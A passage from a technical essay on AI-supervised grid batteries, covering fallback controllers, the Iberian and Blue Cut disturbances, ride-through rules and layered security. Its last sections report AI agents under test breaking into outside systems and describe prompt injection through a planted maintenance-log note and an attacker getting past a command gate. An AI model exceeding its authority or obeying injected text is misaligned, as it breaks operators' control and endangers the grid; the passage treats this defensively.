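Fifty supervisors can act in unison without communicating, because they may use the same model, price forecast or market schedule. The market-data firm Modo Energy reports that the largest frequency deviations occur at the boundaries between trading periods, when many plants change their output.

Routines that are harmless in one building can have a measurable effect across a grid when they run on a shared clock. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (Hartmann, De Din and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that repeats every minute in the frequency of grids on several continents, and traces it mainly to self-tests in the batteries that back up computers and other sensitive equipment. In two of the three buildings compared, power demand peaked just after the start of every minute. Each test is tiny, but in the Nordic grid the combined pattern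 regularly exceeds 10 mHz. These batteries do not trade electricity, and the study does not rule out other contributors.

None of these records involves AI supervisors. Sharing a model across sites could make the problem worse than sharing a market does, because one mistaken forecast might send every site in the wrong direction at once. Using different models would help only if their errors also differed, and models that use the same weather and price data may well make similar errors.

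### Which remedies can one site enforce?

| Remedy | What it limits | Can one site enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower updates | Swings between the supervisor and lower loops | Yes, for its own supervisor |
| Cumulative budgets | Wear, heat and switching at the site | Yes |
| Staggered timing | Simultaneous ramps across many sites | Only for its own start time |
| A combined ramp limit | The total movement of all sites | No; the grid operator has to set and divide it |

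Slower updates are the simplest protection against delayed corrections, but they cannot fix the settings of neighbouring plants. In winter 2024, the plant controllers of several solar farms in Dominion's area acted to correct the same voltage at once. At the worst point, six of them and a conventional generator were responding to each other. Purcell and colleagues explain that engineers had tuned each controller separately, under normal grid conditions. A manufacturer suggested lowering the gain, but Purcell and colleagues call this a stopgap because a new plant or a changed line can require another adjustment.

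Less frequent updates can also make simultaneous movement worse. If fifty supervisors change their setpoints once an hour instead of every five minutes, each change is likely to be larger, and the changes may all happen on the hour. The European market reform made changes more frequent and reduced the hourly deviations.

Staggering the starts helps little unless many sites do it. If one of the fifty starts later, the combined ramp falls from 1,000 to 980 MW a minute. If all fifty spread their starts evenly over 15 minutes, the peak falls to about 670 MW a minute. But if the first site starts at the schedule change, when other power stations begin their 15-minute reduction, the batteries as a group respond too slowly, and the earlier surplus of 3.3 GW becomes a shortage of the same size. Starting the sequence five minutes before the schedule change would reduce the largest mismatch to about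 0.8 GW. Random delays at each site are therefore not enough, and someone has to coordinate the start times with the rest of the grid.

A grid operator can set limits that cover several sites together, but existing limits may apply to each site separately. IESO's *Ramp Rates for Battery Energy Storage System Facilities* explains that IESO, Ontario's grid operator, set ramp requirements for batteries because their near-instant changes can cause difficulties in normal operation. The limit is 100 MW a minute when a battery supplies energy, with no limit when it provides operating reserve, according to RTO Insider's *Battery Developers Seek Relief on IESO Ramp Limits* (2025). The example site, at 20 MW a minute, would comply easily, but ten large sites each using the full allowance could together change their output by 1,000 MW a minute.

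Battery developers object to the cost of ramp limits. ESC, an industry group, argues in *Ramp Rates for Battery Energy Storage System Facilities* (2026) that limiting each facility may reduce revenue just when prices are highest. It expects Ontario to have more than ten battery facilities above 100 MW by 2028, up from two at the time of the original analysis. That growth strengthens its point about lost revenue, but it also means the operator has to manage more batteries changing their power at the same time. For German batteries, Modo Energy estimates that a 15-minute ramp cuts revenue by about 10%, with one-hour batteries losing the most.

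A combined limit could be less restrictive. If the grid operator allowed batteries to move by 500 MW a minute in total, fifty active sites would get 10 MW a minute each, half the example site's present rate. If only 25 sites needed to move, each could keep its full 20 MW a minute. The operator would have to know every site's plans in advance and send each gate its share, and each gate would need a lower default limit to use if the message did not arrive. As with the site's own ramp limit, automatic frequency support should be exempt.

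## What should the site do when the supervisor fails or the grid is disturbed?

A default limit applies when a message from the grid operator is missing, but the site can also lose its own supervisor. Suppose the computer running the AI supervisor crashes while the battery is half full and discharging at 80 MW, in an hour when the operator's default limit is 60 MW. The plant controller keeps dividing the last setpoint among the inverters. The owner must decide beforehand how long that setpoint should stand and what should replace it. The settings below are illustrative.

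### Detecting a silent, late or unfit supervisor

A heartbeat is a short message that the supervisor sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. A supervisor that sends one every 10 seconds sends 8,640 a day. If the network loses 1% of them at random, an alarm triggered by a single missed message would sound falsely about 86 times a day, while one triggered by three in a row would do so about once every four months. Networks often lose messages in bursts, so false alarms after three misses would be more frequent in practice. Waiting for three missed messages takes only 30 seconds.

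A heartbeat can continue after the supervisor stops making decisions if a separate part of the software sends it. To prevent this, the command gate can include a new random number with each set of plant data and require the decision-making program to return that number.

The site need not change its power immediately just because the supervisor has stopped responding. When the gate accepted the 80 MW command, it checked that the battery could sustain that power until the command expired. If the supervisor renews its command every five minutes, the last command still has 10 to 15 minutes left when the supervisor crashes. During that time, the missed heartbeats trigger an alert to the operator. When the command expires, the fallback controller takes over, which is simple, tested and needs nothing from the supervisor.

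An accepted command can become unsuitable before it expires. If six inverters fail at 18:05, the site can deliver 85 MW. The active-power pathway holds back 20 MW of that, so it permits only 65 MW. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) discusses this problem for telephone networks and proposes recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision and watching for changes that invalidate them. This is a research direction with an initial model, but the gate can apply the idea simply by rechecking the running command whenever the number of working inverters changes.

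Late commands are easier to catch. If the supervisor's calculation takes 40 seconds, every command relies on data older than the gate's 30-second limit, so the gate rejects them all. Unfit data need a different check, which compares measurements that should agree. Discharging at 80 MW for 15 minutes removes 20 MWh, or ten percentage points of charge. If the reported charge falls by only two points, either the charge estimate or the power meter is wrong. The cells in the earlier heating example would warm by about 2.4°C in half an hour at 80 MW, so a container's temperature reading is probably stuck if it stays at exactly 25°C.

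The gate can also count rejected commands. Suppose it normally rejects 1% of them, and the site removes the supervisor when three of the last 12 commands, an hour's worth, have been rejected. This rule would remove a healthy supervisor about once in two months. If a fault raised the rejection rate to 30%, the rule would have a 75% chance of catching it within an hour. Altered commands need a separate count. In the home-battery simulation by Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues, the filter intervened in 39.3% of steps, so a rule that treated alterations as failures would have removed that controller almost immediately. Neither count would detect a wrong command that passes every check.

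### Three responses at 80 MW

The simplest response is to hold the last value. Another is to ramp to zero at the site's usual 20 MW per minute. The third is to let the fallback controller follow a local rule, using measurements at the grid connection and a stored copy of the operator's plan. For discharge, the rule could be

P = min(P_plan + P_f, (E − 30) / 0.5).

P_plan is the operator's default of 60 MW, P_f is the plant controller's usual frequency correction, and E is the stored energy in MWh. The last term is the power the battery could sustain for half an hour before reaching 15% charge. The fallback controller also delays any move towards the default that would worsen a frequency deviation. The table assumes that the plant controller keeps correcting for frequency under all three responses and that the default stays at 60 MW.

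| Situation | Hold 80 MW | Ramp to zero | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency, after 5 minutes | 80 MW | 0 MW | 60 MW |
| Frequency 0.3 Hz low, after 5 minutes | 88.8 MW | 8.8 MW | 88.8 MW |
| Frequency 0.3 Hz high, after 5 minutes | 71.2 MW | Charging at 8.8 MW | 51.2 MW |
| Normal frequency, after 2 hours | Nothing; the battery reached 10% charge after an hour | 0 MW | About 4 MW and falling |

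Holding the value works well for a few minutes but badly for an hour. The half-full battery has 80 MWh above its 10% floor, so it can discharge at 80 MW for one hour. The BMS then has to cut the power or disconnect, and the grid may lose 80 MW instantly.

Ramping to zero is the best response for the battery, and an engineer can test it in an afternoon. But when frequency is low, the ramp removes 80 MW of supply and the site returns only 8.8 MW as frequency support. The effect is larger if many sites lose their supervisors together, for example because they share a cloud service. Fifty sites each ramping from 80 MW to zero would remove 4,000 MW in four minutes, more than continental Europe's entire fast reserve.

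The local rule changes the output by only 20 MW and holds it there for about 40 minutes. It then reduces the power from 60 MW to 22 MW over the next half hour as the charge runs down. The rule is harder to test than a ramp, and it depends on an estimate of the stored energy. The operator's plan may also be out of date. The local rule still seems the best of the three options when the supervisor has merely gone silent. Ramping to zero is safer if the site has reason to doubt the battery itself.

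### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general form of this arrangement, called Simplex, in 2001. As Belter and Głąbowski summarise it, Simplex pairs an advanced controller with a simpler safety controller that can take over when the system detects unsafe behaviour. Once engineers have verified the safety controller and the switching rule, they can run an advanced controller that nobody has been able to verify.

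The site has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the plant. Let R be the set of plant states from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits. The advanced controller may continue for another period only if every state the plant could reach during that period lies in R. Engineers often describe R with a Lyapunov function V, whose value never increases while the simple controller is running. If every state with V ≤ c is within the plant's limits, those states can serve as R.

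For the battery, the condition is a matter of counting energy. The supervisor may keep discharging at P megawatts only while

E ≥ 20 + 10 + P/120 + P²/2400.

The 20 MWh floor and the ramp-down term, P²/2400, are the same as in the gate's barrier function. The 10 MWh allows for a charge estimate that is five percentage points too high, and P/120 is the energy that leaves the battery in 30 seconds, in case the data are that old. At 80 MW, the sum is 33.3 MWh, or 16.7% charge. The switching logic checks every second. If it ran only when a command arrived, every five minutes, it would have to add another 6.7 MWh and switch at 20% charge, leaving the supervisor less of the battery to use.

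This condition exposes a gap in the active-power pathway, which lets a command end when the battery's estimated charge is 15%. If that estimate is five points too high, the battery is already at its floor when the command expires, and ramping down from 80 MW discharges another 2.7 MWh. Because expiry depends only on the clock, the switch also has to depend on the plant's state.

The result also depends on what counts as recovery. If the grid operator needs ten minutes' notice to replace 80 MW, the site must keep another 13.3 MWh in reserve and switch at about 23%. Simplex enforces only the limits that engineers have written into R, so the gate still has to catch wrong-sign commands.

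#### Handover and return

A fallback controller should start from what the plant is actually doing. The ramp limit smooths the change from 80 to 60 MW, but the control of reactive power can jump. Suppose the site is absorbing 30 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) to hold down a voltage that is 0.5% above its target. The fallback calculates the amount to absorb as

Q = K × e + I,

where e is the voltage error, K is 10 Mvar per percent, and I is a term that accumulates past errors. If I starts at zero, absorption falls from 30 to 5 Mvar at the moment of handover and the voltage rises. The fallback should therefore set I to 30 − 5 = 25 Mvar as it takes over, so that its first output matches the present one.

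Software can remove the supervisor from control, but a person should normally restore it. If the supervisor could return by itself, a recurring fault might repeatedly switch the site between running with and without it. Before restoring it, the operator can have it send commands to the gate for an hour while the gate withholds them from the plant. The gate should then delete any queued commands.

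| Sign of failure | Response | Who may restore the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Three missed heartbeats | Alarm; the present command stands | Nobody needs to, if the supervisor resumes before expiry |
| No renewal within 15 minutes | Fallback controller takes over | Operator |
| Energy below the switching limit | Fallback at once | Operator, after the battery has recharged |
| Charge or temperature that does not fit the measured power | Fallback at once, or a ramp to zero if the cells may be in danger | Operator, after a technician has found the cause |
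| Three rejections in 12 commands | Fallback at once | Plant operations manager, after a review |

### The Iberian blackout

Disconnecting from the grid is usually the safest way for a power plant to protect its own equipment. On 28 April 2025, a series of such disconnections brought down the grid in mainland Spain and Portugal and cut off power to more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first blackout of its kind, caused by excessive voltage. The panel did not identify AI as a cause.

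Voltage depends largely on reactive power, rising when equipment supplies it and falling when equipment absorbs it. A long transmission line carrying little power supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded grid. Spain's grid was lightly loaded that day partly because solar plants were meeting nearby demand. EPRI (2025), an American power industry research institute, had linked this pattern to high voltages there.

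Two oscillations came before the collapse, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report. In the first, power and voltage swung 0.63 times a second, and investigators traced the source to power converters in one area of southern Spain. The second was a known swing between distant parts of the European grid, at 0.2 times a second. Following an agreed procedure, operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected internal lines. This stopped the oscillations but also left less power on each line and raised the voltage.

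| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.2 Hz |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
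| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29, about 90 seconds after the voltage began its final rise.

Most renewable plants in Spain were operating at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power regardless of voltage. If such a plant absorbs 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it delivers, cutting 500 MW of output also removes 100 Mvar of absorption, and the voltage rises. A plant under voltage control would have responded by absorbing more. EPRI reported that Spain had for many years required plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The grid operator was due to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

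Several conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage also fell short of the reactive power required of them. Spanish rules set no standard for how quickly they should respond and no financial penalty for missing the requirement. The operator had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand and had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

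The margin between the permitted grid voltage and the generators' trip limits was also small. Most of Europe limits its 400 kV grid to 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV in some conditions, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants tripped below these levels, and some tripped instantly, with no delay to let a brief peak pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable rules. Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the remaining plants closer to their trip limits.

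Automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. It disconnects customers when frequency falls, which corrects a shortage of power but does not lower high voltage. In the panel's simulations, a grid with more inertia (more energy stored in heavy rotating machines) would still have fallen out of step. A larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

Observers disagree about which causes of the blackout mattered most. Nicholas Etherden, a grid specialist quoted in Digital Substation, blames voltage control "primarily in conventional generation". The panel's analysis gives less support for ranking the causes. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including the fixed power factor of the renewable plants.

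The blackout changes the comparison between the three responses for a battery owner. At 80 MW and the same fixed power factor, the example site would absorb 16 Mvar. Ramping active power to zero would also end that absorption, and fifty such sites would together remove 800 Mvar of absorption in four minutes. Inverters that stay switched on can avoid this loss because they can absorb reactive power without discharging the battery. If the site is rated at 100 MVA, it can absorb up to 60 Mvar at 80 MW and 100 Mvar at zero. A fallback controller should therefore keep controlling voltage even when it reduces active power to zero.

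The direct-current link to France was set to transfer constant power, and Power Magazine reports that it was still doing so as the grid collapsed in the blackout. A battery site holding a fixed setpoint would be just as unresponsive unless the plant controller could correct the setpoint.

The blackout also disrupted telecommunications and cut voice links to generators and local network companies. Some attempts to restart parts of the grid failed, and solar plants that operators could not control made small restored areas harder to keep stable. An AI supervisor that started discharging the battery because prices had jumped could black out a restored area again. After a blackout, the example site should therefore keep its cell protection running and stay disconnected until the grid operator tells it to return.

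### The Blue Cut fire disturbance

Plants can also disconnect when voltage and frequency are abnormal for only a fraction of a second. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500 kV line at 11:45, and the line's protection correctly cleared it in about 41 milliseconds. Solar plants across the region then stopped delivering 1,178 MW, although the fault had not cut off any of them. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) explains the loss.

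About 700 MW tripped because of a false frequency reading. The fault distorted the voltage wave, and the inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. They were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at that frequency, which is less than one cycle of the grid's voltage. Many manufacturers had read a curve in NERC's standard as requiring an immediate trip at 57 Hz, but NERC meant only to allow a trip there if necessary to protect equipment.

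Another 450 MW was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but stops injecting current. Most inverters of the time did this whenever voltage went more than 10% above or below normal. They should have resumed quickly but took about two minutes to restore output. A further 100 MW tripped on excessive direct current, for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found. The figures come from measurements taken every few seconds, so the true loss may have been larger. Investigators counted eleven similar events in less than nine months.

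NERC recommended a delay before frequency trips and a return to normal output within five seconds of momentary cessation. To recover that quickly, the example site would need an exemption from its ordinary ramp limit of 20 MW per minute. Under that limit, it would take four minutes to return to 80 MW after a fault that lasted 41 milliseconds.

The problem persisted in 2024. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four losses of generation in the western grid that year, each after protection had correctly cleared a fault. One of them, on 20 May, involved 698 MW of solar, wind and battery plants.

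### Ride-through rules and their status

Ride-through means that a plant "remains connected and continues to operate" through a voltage or frequency disturbance. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) approved this definition. Three sets of rules cover ride-through in the United States.

IEEE 1547 applies to smaller resources on local distribution networks. IEEE was revising it when the Blue Cut report was written, and the 2018 edition added ride-through requirements. The standard is binding only where a state regulator or utility adopts it. Small plants matter too, because rooftop solar systems in Spain also disconnected as the voltage rose. The expert panel recommended high-voltage ride-through for them as well.

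IEEE 2800, published in 2022, is a voluntary standard for inverter plants on the transmission grid. FERC declined to require NERC to use it, finding no evidence that it was better than a standard of NERC's own. The industry is still working out how to check whether a plant complies. ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, has scheduled sessions on IEEE 2800 and its companion on conformity assessment, IEEE 2800.2, for October 2026 and January 2027.

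NERC's mandatory standard, *PRC-029-1* (2024), uses IEEE 2800's idea of zones of voltage and time in which a plant must stay connected. It applies to battery plants as well as solar and wind. A plant must keep exchanging current with the grid during a disturbance, which restricts momentary cessation, and its output must then return to the earlier level. It must ride through up to four voltage deviations within ten seconds and frequency changes of up to 5 Hz per second. Owners may disconnect to protect hardware in four situations, including when the plant must disconnect to clear a fault.

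The standard took effect on 1 October 2026 for plants in the bulk electric system and will apply to smaller ones from 1 January 2027. Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs* puts the lower threshold at 20 MVA and a 60 kV connection. Plants that were running before April 2025 must already have a compliant design, but their owners have to demonstrate compliance in operation only as they install monitoring equipment.

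Enforcement will be gradual. ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, explains in its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) that staff may use discretion where owners cannot finish design changes because too few manufacturers and vendors are available. Owners of existing plants whose hardware cannot comply have until 1 October 2027 to file for an exemption, which can last until they replace the hardware.

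The exemptions drew objections from both sides. The wind developer Ørsted told FERC that the standard could delay or cancel projects, and Louisiana's utility regulator argued that exempting old plants favoured their owners and threatened reliability. Both objections have some merit, because a grid operator needs power from old and new plants. FERC approved the standard but directed NERC to consider relief for projects that had ordered equipment before the rules existed. According to *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026), the resulting revision, PRC-029-2, passed its final ballot on 7 August 2026. It cannot take effect until FERC approves it.

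### Conflicts to settle in advance

Ride-through rules limit when a battery may disconnect from the grid, but battery safety sometimes requires disconnection. Nobody can weigh the two during a 41-millisecond fault, so the site's owner, the battery manufacturer and the grid operator have to agree beforehand on when the battery should disconnect, and build that decision into the layer that will act on it.

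| Conflict | What to settle | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A cell is overheating while the grid is short of power | Disconnect the affected container and keep the others running | BMS |
| A voltage dip disturbs the battery's direct-current side | How long the battery can tolerate it, and trip delays that use that time | BMS and inverter settings |
| Grid voltage is high | Absorb reactive power and stay connected up to the equipment's tested limit | Inverters and plant controller |
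| Charge is low while frequency is low | How much energy to reserve for support, and how to reduce power when it runs out | Plant controller, including in fallback |
| The supervisor fails during a disturbance | Keep the present output until frequency recovers or energy runs short | Fallback controller |
| The grid returns after a blackout | Wait for the grid operator's permission, with cell protection on | Interlock and operator |

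In the first conflict, the BMS should act at once, because a burning container is dangerous whatever the grid needs. But it need not disconnect the whole site. If each container has its own inverter, losing one removes 2.5 MW, which the others can make up.

Voltage dips are harder, because a trip that looks protective may be the result of a poor setting, as in the field cases from Johnson and colleagues. An owner should ask the manufacturer for suitable settings before connection and test them with four dips in ten seconds, because a battery that tolerates one dip may trip on the third. If the cells or contactors cannot tolerate the required time, the manufacturer has to change the hardware, or the owner of an existing plant has to seek an exemption. Lengthening the delay beyond what the equipment can withstand could cause a battery fire.

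A small reserve can be enough for frequency support when the battery's charge is low. Providing 20 MW for 15 minutes uses 5 MWh, so the site could stop ordinary trading at 17.5% charge and keep the energy between 17.5% and 15% for support. The grid operator has to know that support ends at 15%.

Many conflicts are less severe if the BMS reduces power before it trips. Suppose ten of the 40 containers are hot and the BMS halves their permitted power to 1.25 MW each. The plant controller can raise the other 30 to 2.25 MW each, and the site still delivers 80 MW. The power left for frequency support falls from 20 MW to 7.5 MW, and the site has to report the lower figure to the grid operator immediately.

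## What if an attacker, or the AI itself, goes beyond the permitted commands?

The failures considered so far are crashes and mistakes within the AI supervisor's permitted pathways. The supervisor could also send a command that no pathway permits, either because an attacker has taken control of it or because the model itself exceeds its authority. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, which the tests did not cover. At the battery site, the damage from such a command depends on which equipment rejects it.

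### Limits in the instructions and limits in the device

An owner might write "never exceed 80 MW" in a language model's instructions. The model reads that limit along with forecasts, alarms and maintenance notes, then generates a command, but nothing forces the command to obey the limit. A note that reads "limit raised to 100 MW for Tuesday's test" could lead the model to request 100 MW on Wednesday. Someone with access to the maintenance log could also plant a sentence there to mislead the model, which security engineers call prompt injection. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI systems.

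Testing gives only weak assurance, partly because developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. If a model stays within the limit in 1,000 random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 288 commands a day, that would be nearly one violation a day. An attacker would also look for inputs the tests missed.

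The plant controller can enforce the same limit with a simple range check. Engineers can test the check with a few values, such as 80, 81, −80 and −81 MW and "not a number", and its result does not depend on anything the model has read. The written instruction is still useful because it reduces the number of requests the command gate has to reject.

### One attacker, three requests

Suppose an attacker controls the supervisor's computer at 18:00, when the operator's plan allows discharging. The attacker sends three requests: raise the set current of the relay at the site's edge, discharge at 100 MW, and discharge at 80 MW.

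The gate first checks identity. It accepts a message only if it carries a digital signature made with the supervisor's own key, which stops requests from any other computer. This check stops none of these three, because they come from the right machine. The supervisor should still have its own identity, because if it used an operator's account, the attacker could do everything the operator may do, such as resetting a lockout. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise keeping the AI's identity distinct in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from those of people and other machines.

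If the identity check fails, the network zone limits where the attacker can go. A firewall lets the supervisor's computer connect to the gate and nothing else, so the relay request cannot go straight to the relay. An attacker who gains administrator rights on the firewall can remove this barrier and might then bypass the gate. It is safer to wire the site so that the only cable from the supervisor's zone to the plant controller runs through the gate.

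The gate then checks the content of each request. It rejects the relay request because no pathway lets the supervisor set that value, and it does not pass 100 MW because the limit is 80 MW.

The last check is device permission, where the receiving equipment limits what it will accept. The plant controller could give the gate a single input, for the power setpoint, and enforce its own limits of −80 and 80 MW on it. Operators would use a separate input that allows 100 MW. The relay could refuse new settings until someone turns a key on its front panel. If a fault made the gate pass everything, the first two requests would still fail. With older devices, the owner may have to add a small filter in front that passes only approved writes, because Modbus in its basic form cannot verify who sent a message.

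The request for 80 MW passes all four checks because the pathway permits it. An attacker who controls the supervisor gains its full authority, so the pathway should permit no more than the supervisor needs.

As with protection, shared weaknesses can undo the benefit of separate checks. If 5% of unauthorised requests came from attackers with a password that got past all four checks, at least 5% would get through, however strong each check was.

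### Should an AI have any path into the control network?

Bisa, in T&D World, would remove the path from the AI to the control network. The one-way gateway in this scheme can have a light source on the control network's side and a light sensor on the other, with no fibre to carry data back. Even an attacker who controlled every program on the AI's side could not send anything through it to the control network. The AI's recommendations would reach operators only on a screen. Bisa calls this principle "non-negotiable" and cites a pipeline operator whose SCADA data flows out to analysis software while nothing returns.

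The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is less absolute. It favors designs that push data out of the control network or pass it through a broker, an intermediary between that network and the AI system, "without granting persistent inbound access". This is meant to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route for attackers. But the guidance does not forbid active control, so some commands could still come back into the control network.

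*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) takes a third position, setting limits according to the type of AI and the harm that the controlled system could do. The briefing, by a group of control-system suppliers and other specialists, is hosted by the International Society of Automation's cybersecurity alliance but is not the society's official view. In the most critical systems, a generative model may only advise, and a person acting as "command broker" decides. Machine learning may act alone in these systems if engineers can verify through testing that its behaviour is deterministic. In the least critical systems, even a generative model may take limited actions by itself.

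The briefing ranks electrical systems by the impact categories in NERC's cyber security standards. A single 100 MW battery would probably be in the lowest category, so a language model could perhaps adjust its setpoint. A control centre commanding fifty such sites might be in a higher category.

However, a deterministic decision can still be wrong. In one of the briefing's fictional cases, a machine-learning forecast allows a car-charging station too much power, and the overloaded supply line disconnects. The briefing concludes that checks against live SCADA data could have prevented the failure. It also describes how engineers of earlier high-risk digital systems enclosed a complex controller in a simple logic device that they could test fully. The command gate applies the same idea to the AI supervisor.

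#### What bounded action needs

Most of the supervisor's traffic would still work with a one-way gateway, because plant data, the gate's current limits and the final setpoint travel outward. The gateway would block one short inward message every five minutes, containing the setpoint, its expiry time, a serial number and the random number from the gate. Without that message, the supervisor cannot adjust power, renew a command or show that its decision-making program is running. An operator could still type in 24 hourly values a day, though 288 five-minute values would be impractical, so the one-way design suits an advisory supervisor.

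The inward message can be as small as a single byte, which is enough to encode all 161 whole-megawatt setpoints from −80 to 80 MW. An ordinary network connection could carry almost anything, including login attempts and new firmware.

The guidance recommends brokers for data leaving the plant, but the site could use one for setpoints too. The supervisor would leave its message on a broker outside the control network. Every five minutes, the gate would connect to the broker, collect the message and disconnect. The firewall would refuse any connection started from outside. An attacker in control of the supervisor could then request a wrong setpoint but could not explore the plant's network.

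Some risk remains, because the program that reads the message might have a flaw that a malformed message could exploit. Bisa's one-way gateway would remove that risk. It is the better choice for relay settings, since an operator approves each change anyway and can enter it by hand. The risk of the narrow inward channel seems reasonable to accept for a power setpoint that the plant controller also limits.

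### What attackers have reached

#### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, the Department of Homeland Security's Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory damaged a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing a circuit breaker. Waltman's *Aurora* gives the generator's weight as 27 tons. EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) explains that a generator that loses its load speeds up and falls out of step with the grid. If the breaker then closes, the grid abruptly pulls the generator back into step, which puts great stress on the shaft.

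The test therefore reached the control of a breaker. Ordinary protection may respond too late to such an attack. In one EPRI example, a generator suddenly loses 400 MW and is already far out of step when its frequency relay reacts 0.4 seconds later. A better local safeguard is a synchronism check, an interlock that stops a breaker from closing while the voltages on its two sides are out of step. EPRI also considers locking the breaker out after a trip, delaying its reclosing, and wiring two contacts in series so that both must close before the breaker does. It warns that an attacker who controls the generator's own breaker is hard to stop.

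Accounts differ on whether the synchronism check was working during the test. GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015) describes breaker operations without the check, assuming an attacker had defeated it. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* maintains that all the usual protection was on, including synchronism checks. If GE is right, the main lesson is to secure the check against tampering, but if Control Global is right, the usual protection was inadequate even when it worked. NERC (2010) acknowledged that there was "no single answer" and recommended both better protection engineering and tighter control of access.

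#### The 2017 attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system at a refinery in the Middle East. According to a US Department of Justice indictment unsealed in 2022, they installed malware known as Triton to stop the safety system from working. The malware instead caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Going to a safe state after an internal fault was therefore one local safeguard that mattered. Another is a key switch on the safety controller that blocks program changes until someone turns it by hand, though it helps only if staff turn it back after maintenance.

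Keeping protection independent of an AI supervisor would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers directly targeted the safety system. Protection needs its own defences against unauthorised changes, whether or not a site uses AI.

#### The Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, an attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with two heat and power plants and a manufacturer. At the farms, the attacker damaged the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and command the substations, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national computer-security team. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating. CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

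In two cases the attacker also disabled protection relays. A farm can keep generating with a disabled relay, but a short circuit could then last longer and do more damage. Many digital relays have a contact that changes position when the relay fails. If that contact is wired to an alarm that does not use the site's network, the alarm would alert staff even during an attack. A separate backup relay could still clear the short circuit.

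CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on the smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 people. The attacker entered from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote equipment, and stopped the plant's process controllers. This shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

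| Check | Wind and solar farms | Smaller heat and power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Remote access required no second proof of identity | A controller on the mobile network still had its default password |
| Network zone | Administrator rights on the firewall gave access to every zone | Any device on the mobile network could connect to any other |
| Device permission | Many devices had default passwords, and many controllers loaded firmware without checking its signature | The attacker could stop the process controllers and lock staff out of them |
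| What held | Some operator computers with their own passwords | The plant's main firewall, and backups of the control programs |

Better device settings would have made some of the damage harder to cause. CERT Polska notes that the manufacturer's recommended setup would have disabled the account the attacker used on the relays. Some of the substation controllers could check the signature on new firmware, but none had that feature switched on. Signature checking would not have been a complete defence, because the feature had a flaw.

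A one-way gateway on an AI supervisor's link would not have protected the heat and power plant, because the attacker used a connection that served the grid operator. A battery site usually has a similar connection. CERT Polska advises owners to treat such a network like the Internet if they cannot verify its security. They should also permit only listed connections, and whoever runs the network should isolate the devices on it from one another.

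The plant's owner at first blamed maintenance contractors, and staff began recovery while the attacker was still in the network. Resetting the controllers also erased their logs. The example site should therefore store the gate's log on a separate machine, and staff should treat an unexplained command as a possible attack before they restore the supervisor.

### False measurements

All four checks can pass a harmful command if the measurements behind it are false. Suppose the battery is at 12% charge and an attacker on the data link changes the reported value to 30%. A request for 60 MW then has a valid signature, matches the operator's plan and passes the gate's energy calculation. The BMS can still refuse it because it measures the cells directly. A device that checks commands against its own sensors is the best defence here because an attacker on the network cannot alter what those sensors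 measure.

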